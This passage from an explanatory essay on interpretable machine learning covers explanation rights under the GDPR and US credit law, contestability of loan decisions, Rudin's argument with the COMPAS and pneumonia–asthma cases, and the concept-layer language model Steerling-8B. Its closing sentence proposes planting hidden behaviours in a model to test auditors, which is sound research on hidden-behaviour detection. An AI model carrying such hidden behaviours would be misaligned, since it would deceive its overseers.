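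Explanation methods work well for debugging because engineers can check an explanation against the model, whereas a rejected loan applicant usually has to rely on what the lender discloses.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main protection comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Articles 13 to 15 require organisations that make automated decisions about people to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such decisions, the person affected can generally demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

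The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision only in Recital 71, an introductory passage that, unlike the articles, is not legally binding. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) therefore concluded in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation. They expected the EU's Court of Justice to settle what the regulation did require.

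The court has since strengthened individuals' position. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), it held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Sending them a complicated formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is the kind of information a counterfactual explanation provides.

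The EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when Bordt and colleagues wrote, now gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

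The United States has no general federal right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has long had a rule for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an applicant must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The rule applies whatever kind of model the lender uses and doesn't prescribe a method for working out the reasons.

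### Explanations from an interested party

These laws leave the explanation to the organisation that made the decision. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative if everyone involved wants to improve the system, as in debugging, and adversarial if the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank that rejects an applicant knows she may use the explanation against it, and providers can shape explanations to look harmless.

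A complicated model generally has no single true explanation, so an outside examiner can't solve this by demanding one. Explanations are also limited to the model's inputs. If smoking caused a patient's disease but the data contain only age and blood pressure, an explanation may point to age. An examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model, but usually not whether it is the right one to give.

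Even the consistency check requires running the model on inputs of the examiner's choice. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access no longer needs the bank's explanations. She can look for discrimination directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups in a dataset she selects. Full access to the code and training data would allow even more powerful tests. Without access to the model, she would have to pool the explanations that individual applicants receive. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this often provides too few cases.

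The argument works best when the examiner knows what to look for. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know which legally relevant properties such queries can establish. The argument also applies less well to individual applicants, who have no access to the model. If a bank tells an applicant that it rejected her because of missed payments, the explanation may be incomplete, but she can check whether the missed payments are hers.

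### Whether an explanation helps to contest a decision

A rejected applicant may want to know what to change to be accepted (recourse), or she may think the decision is wrong and want it reversed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding a reversal. An explanation could help her do this, but so could evidence that the model was very uncertain about her case.

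Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would oblige a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. Suppose it approves applicants whose probability of repayment exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The lender doesn't know the true probability $p(x)$, so it applies an estimate $\hat p$ to the data it has on file, $\tilde x$, which may differ from the true data $x$. The decision is wrong by the lender's own standard if

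$$\mathbf 1[\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau]\;\neq\;\mathbf 1[p(x)>\tau]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that the applicant would have got the loan with €10 more income. She objects that two people so alike should get the same decision. If she is right, the model has made a mistake, but the explanation doesn't show whether the mistake is rejecting her or approving the slightly richer person.

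Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and anchors. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve the applicant's chances, some of the model's estimates for cases near hers are probably wrong, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. If an anchor conflicts with what everyone regards as a sufficient reason for approval, the model may have made a wrong decision about someone like her, but not necessarily about her. Almost every model makes some errors, so a lender could accept these findings and still refuse the loan.

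These results depend on the applicant's intuitions being correct, which they may not be. Lenders have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, and a very high income can be a bad sign if it is irregular.

She would have a much stronger case if her data were wrong. In the loan model used earlier, an applicant with a high income scores 40 with missed payments and 90 with a clean record. If the missed payments belong to someone else with the same name, correcting the file raises her score above the threshold of 60. To discover this, she needs to see her data and try corrected values in the model.

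She could also present evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating, for example, might produce early drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for an ideal predictor, considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the lender or school has no model that includes the new evidence, so the applicant or student has to persuade a human.

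Their remaining suggestion uses the Rashomon set, which they define as the models that the same development process could have produced with other reasonable or arbitrary choices, such as a different random seed. For one applicant, they calculate

$$\hat\theta=\min\{\text{share of models that approve},\ \text{share of models that reject}\}$$

If 30 of 100 such models approve her and 70 reject her, $\hat\theta$ is 0.3. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong. This is a good reason for a human to review the case, but it doesn't prove that her rejection was a mistake, because the 70 models may be right.

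An explanation can still help her begin. If it lists missed payments, she knows which part of her file to check. An explanation can also support a complaint about discrimination, a kind of objection that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside. In Wachter and colleagues' experiment, the counterfactuals that changed a student's race could be grounds for such a complaint, even if the prediction was accurate.

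Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people rights to the stronger kinds of evidence. The right to express a view could cover new evidence, and the duty to correct inaccurate data could cover access to one's file. They acknowledge that training many models is expensive and that access to a model may reveal trade secrets. Their argument also relies on lenders wanting to approve everyone who would repay. A bank with that motive may be glad to correct one applicant's file but still resist looking for a flaw that affects thousands of others. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who would supply the evidence or mediate in such a conflict.

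## Interpretable models compared with explained black boxes

A lender could prevent some of these disputes by using a model that applicants can read. With a short scorecard, a rejected applicant could add up the points herself and see whether the lender had used the wrong data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models instead of black boxes with added explanations. Its author, Cynthia Rudin, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or its owner keeps it secret.

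### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first premise is that a post-hoc explanation, by which she means a second model that imitates the black box, must be wrong on some inputs. If it matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and a person who receives it can't tell whether hers is one of those cases.

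Even an imitation that always agrees with the original model may use different features. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not use it.

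This premise applies to LIME and other approximations, but less well to other methods. A gradient correctly gives the slope of the model's output, and a verified counterfactual does reverse the decision. Rudin objects that such methods leave out too much. A saliency map shows which part of an image affects the output but not how. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog. A counterfactual for a loan applicant should describe the change that is easiest for the applicant, but the lender doesn't know whether that is paying off debt or getting a better job.

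The second premise is that an interpretable model often predicts as well as a black box. Rudin finds this especially likely for tables of data whose columns have a plain meaning, such as age or income. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these brought significant improvements, which a comparison on a fixed dataset does not measure.

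The third premise is meant to explain why accurate simple models exist. Limited data usually can't single out one best model, so the Rashomon set may be large. If it contains many different functions, some of them are probably close to a simple function that is also accurate enough to belong to the set. Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

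That is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, because a Rashomon set could contain a vast number of neural networks and no short list of rules. Simplicity doesn't make a model sound either. In the X-ray example, the simplest accurate model predicts pneumonia whenever it detects the hospital tag, so a training method that rewards simplicity might well produce it. The engineer would notice the problem if "hospital tag" were a named feature in the model, but the features of an image are unnamed pixels.

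### Three rules and COMPAS

Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It searches for the rule list $f$ with the lowest value of

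$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\neq y_i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, and its size is the number of rules. With $\lambda=0.005$, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the error by at least half a percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses theorems to exclude most of them and found the best list for these data in under a minute.

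*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, compares rule lists with COMPAS on ten test sets. The rule lists had an average accuracy of 66.5% and COMPAS 66.0%, a much smaller difference than the variation between test sets. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information per person. If staff enter 1% of them incorrectly, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. A judge can also see from the rule list that it doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS doesn't use it either, but Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

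The comparison is weaker evidence for the second premise than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The example therefore shows that a public model can match a secret one, which matters for the courts, but it provides little evidence about whether simple models can match complicated ones.

It also shows that a readable model can have a fault that no one could find by reading it. The rule lists and COMPAS both had much higher false positive rates for black people than for white people, meaning they more often predicted an arrest that did not happen. The three rules don't mention race, so someone has to run them on data from both groups and count the errors to find the difference.

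### The asthma rule

The best-known case for interpretable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system learned readable rules, including the surprising rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

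The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent patients with asthma home because a model had learned this pattern would deprive them of the care that had protected earlier patients.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to correct this, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could fix it by changing a single weight.

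Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had one term for each feature and ten more for pairs of features. It again learned that asthma lowers risk. It also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk, perhaps because these patients also receive earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had missed both of these patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that the neural networks had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but the rule-based system had not, so nobody thought to check for it. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find out what another has learned from the same data.

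The asthma fault was visible partly because asthma was a column in the data and had its own graph, which anyone looking through the 56 graphs would come across. Recognizing the fault also required knowing that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. A test on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because they had received the same care. As Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a model scores better on such a test if it learns these patterns. He considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who presumably want to predict outcomes under normal care, but not for deciding on treatment.

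The additive form also made the fault easy to repair. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so a doctor can delete the asthma term without shifting the average score, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The data can't show how far to raise it, because they contain few people with asthma who didn't get intensive care. Deleting the term after training is safer than training a new model without the asthma column, since the new model could learn part of the same pattern from related features such as wheezing.

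Even a clear graph can mislead a reader who doesn't know how staff recorded the data. The heart rate curve shows about the same risk anywhere between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but the dataset contains no recorded values in that range, apparently because staff entered normal heart rates as zero.

The case doesn't show that an explained black box would have hidden the asthma fault. Someone could have changed the asthma entry for a few patients, seen the neural network's predicted risk fall, and then tested the other features the same way. In the earlier test with missing ages, people found the fault about as often with SHAP plots of a black box as with an additive model. The additive model has a clearer advantage in repair, because no single part of a neural network contains the effect of asthma.

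### Accuracy by type of data

Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, report that most methods perform about equally well on features with a plain meaning, if someone tunes them properly. They recommend considering a neural network for raw data such as pixels and sound recordings. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this on two public datasets. One task was to predict which Portuguese students would fail their final year, and the other was to predict which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. The table combines their results with those of Caruana and colleagues:

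| Task | Measure | Best interpretable model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | AUC | 0.858 | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | AUC | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Failing students | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Failing students | Precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Expensive houses | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Expensive houses | Precision in top quarter | 0.78 | 0.85 |

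The pneumonia row leaves out the neural networks of the 1990s, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data and so roughly equalled the additive model. The accuracy figures for students and houses make the models look more alike than they are, because always predicting the more common outcome would score 0.77 for students and 0.75 for houses.

Precision in the top quarter is more useful than overall accuracy to a tax office that can inspect only 25% of houses. It is the share of the model's highest-ranked houses that are expensive. The best black box was 7 percentage points ahead on this measure, so an office that chose its model by overall accuracy would not notice the precision it gave up.

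Researchers' interests may also affect such comparisons. Caruana and colleagues tested their own method, as did the team behind CORELS. Rudin points to the opposite bias in other papers, where researchers tend to tune rival methods poorly and leave out datasets on which their own method has no advantage. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that interpretable and black-box models performed equally well on the data.

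For images, Rudin cites networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. This suggests that interpretable models need not be much less accurate on images either, but it is less certain whether people can really follow how such a network works.

### Understanding a readable model

Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understand interpretable models better. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. Each participant saw one black box, with or without SHAP scores, and one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression. Participants predicted each model's output for a student or house and named the feature that most influenced its output overall.

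Black boxes and interpretable models did not differ significantly on either task, and participants found the interpretable models more confusing. They did worst at naming the most important feature when they saw a decision tree, because they often picked the feature at the top whether or not it mattered most. The tree described the model completely and correctly, so the mistake came from how participants read it. This agrees with the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which a clear model made people worse at noticing its mistakes.

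The study is weaker evidence against interpretable models than it first appears. All participants, including those with the plain black box, received a list of the most important features overall, so the study compared a summary alone with a summary plus further details. Each participant answered only one question of each type per model. Bell and colleagues also say that the question about the most important feature confused some people, who answered for the individual student or house. Participants did not have to find or repair faults, the tasks where Rudin and Caruana see the main benefit of interpretable models.

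### Large models, concepts and prototypes

Models that are easy to read when small may become hard to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The model had 4,456 terms, too many for experts to examine carefully, so the researchers instead looked at three patients and listed the six terms that raised each one's risk most. For one patient, all six were drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy.

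A list like this resembles a feature attribution, except that its scores are exactly the ones the model adds up. It can help a doctor understand a patient, but a term as dangerous as the one for asthma might never appear on it, because that term lowered the predicted risk. To find such a term, someone would have to search through thousands of graphs or sort them by importance, and sorting could still leave a rare but dangerous term near the bottom.

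Rudin describes a type of model that can grow large and still give short reasons. A lender might use hundreds of conditions and reject anyone who meets at least one, such as "at least four bad past trades". Each rejected applicant would need to see only the condition she met, but an engineer who wants to check the whole model would still have to read every condition.

Concept bottleneck models have a different weakness, called concept leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name doesn't indicate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) describes an example in which a concept named "sports" also encodes information about gender. The reported contribution of this concept to an output may be correct, but a reader who sees only the word "sports" will misunderstand why the model produced that output.

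Leakage happens because training rewards the model for using any information that improves its predictions. A network that grades knee X-rays could use slightly different values of "bone spurs" to encode which hospital took the image, and a radiologist would see nothing odd about a value of 0.8. Developers can reduce this risk by training the concept stage separately, so that errors in the final grade don't affect it, but the values may still reflect whatever is correlated with bone spurs in the data.

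The image networks that Rudin recommends have a similar problem. During training, the network selects parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new image, it scores how similar parts of the image are to each prototype and takes a weighted sum of the scores. The prototypes and scores are part of the model's actual calculation.

However, the network also learns its own measure of similarity. A person who sees two birds' heads side by side will probably assume that the network matched their shape or markings, but it may have matched the lighting or the blur of the background. The display shows which parts matched but not how they matched, so Rudin's objection to saliency maps applies here too. If the engineer's X-ray classifier used prototypes, one might be the hospital tag, which she would recognise at once. She would have more trouble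 with a prototype that showed ordinary lung tissue but matched images by the contrast settings of one hospital's machine.

### Whether both kinds should face the same tests

Valerie Chen and colleagues would put interpretable models through the same tests as post-hoc methods. Rudin favours interpretable models much more strongly. She suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

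An additive model's graphs show its exact calculation, so they don't need to be tested for faithfulness, as post-hoc explanations do. Simple models also have a theoretical advantage, because explanations of single predictions are guaranteed to be informative about other cases only if the model's complexity is limited. But neither advantage shows that people will find faults or make better decisions. By Rudin's own definition, an interpretable model is usually constrained to be "useful to someone" or to follow what experts know about the subject. Only a test with the people concerned can show whether a model is useful to them.

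If an interpretable model and a black-box model perform equally well on the measure that matters, choosing the interpretable one is reasonable even before such a test, because it removes one source of error and is easier to repair. The tax office has a harder choice, since its precision would be 7 points lower with the interpretable model. It would need to know how many faults its staff would catch by reading the model.

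A third option is to train neural networks to follow rules that experts write in advance, which Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) favour in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*. This could have stopped a network from learning that asthma lowers the risk of death, but only if someone had thought to write that rule. They also note that most software for this approach is either a small demonstration or hard to obtain.

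### Steerling-8B

Language models are a difficult case for Rudin's argument because nobody can replace one with a short list of rules. Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models, instead built Steerling-8B, a language model with a stage that people can read. It has about eight billion parameters and learns by filling in hidden words. Julius Adebayo, who led the earlier studies of scrambled networks and unknown shortcuts, developed it with Madsen and other colleagues.

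They first needed a list of concepts. Software tagged 44 million short passages, grouped the tags and named the groups, which eventually produced 33,732 labels. Another model then applied these labels to 1.5 trillion tokens of training text. The concept layer sits just before the final step, in which the model scores every possible next piece of text. It splits the vector $h$ that reaches this step into three parts:

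$$h=\underbrace{\sum_i k_iK_i}_{\text{labelled concepts}}+\underbrace{\sum_j u_jU_j}_{\text{unlabelled concepts}}+\varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of labelled concept $i$, and $K_i$ is the vector that the model has learned for it. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ do the same for a much larger set of concepts that the model forms without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The final step is linear, so the score $\ell_y$ of a token $y$ with weights $W_y$ is the sum of three contributions:

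$$\ell_y=\Big(\sum_i k_iK_i\Big)^{\!\top}W_y+\Big(\sum_j u_jU_j\Big)^{\!\top}W_y+\varepsilon^\top W_y$$

This decomposition is exact because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, so the equation would hold even if the concepts were meaningless and the remainder contributed everything. Madsen and colleagues therefore train the model to keep the remainder small. On average, concepts account for 87.6% of the combined size of the three contributions.

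That figure counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. Suppose the labelled concepts contribute 1 point to a token's score, the unlabelled ones 7 points and the remainder 1 point. The concepts' share would be 89%, although a reader could name the concepts behind only 11% of the score. The decomposition also covers only the last step. It may show that a concept for kidney disease made a word more likely, but not why the earlier layers activated that concept. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

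To test the names, eight people rated how well they fitted lists of characteristic words for 34 concepts. The software's names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. But the word lists came from the labelled text, so the study shows that the names suit the labels, not that the trained model uses each concept as its name suggests. To check the model's use of the concepts, Madsen and colleagues asked a language model to compare each name with the tokens that the concept favours most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

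Steerling-8B also scores the words in its prompt, using integrated gradients with a hidden word as the baseline. Hidden words appear constantly in the model's training, which should reduce the missingness bias that affects other models. The method still uses some unfamiliar inputs, because it evaluates blends of a hidden word and the real one, which never appear in training.

Training Steerling-8B took about $7.6\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Open models of similar size used 2 to 16 times as much computation, and Steerling-8B came within about 10% of their average benchmark performance. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in their data and design. Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a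 small amount that doesn't grow with scale. The smallest models make this trend hard to estimate, because the concept layer accounted for about 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

Developers can also use concepts to change the model's behaviour, much as doctors can edit the asthma term. In the first attempts, subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing had the side effect of making unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The developers now subtract a concept only from the token scores that it raises.

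These results don't show that people can find the model's faults. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the results and chose the four measures of interpretability. Three of them closely follow its training goals for the model, and the fourth is the language model's rating of the names. None involves a person looking for a fault. The 33,732 labels include 38 for references to demographic groups and eight for topics related to AI alignment, which might help an auditor. But a fault that matches no label could end up among the unlabelled concepts. A better test would be to plant hidden behaviours in Steerling-8B, as AuditBench did with other models, and compare how often auditors find them using the concept scores and using chat alone.
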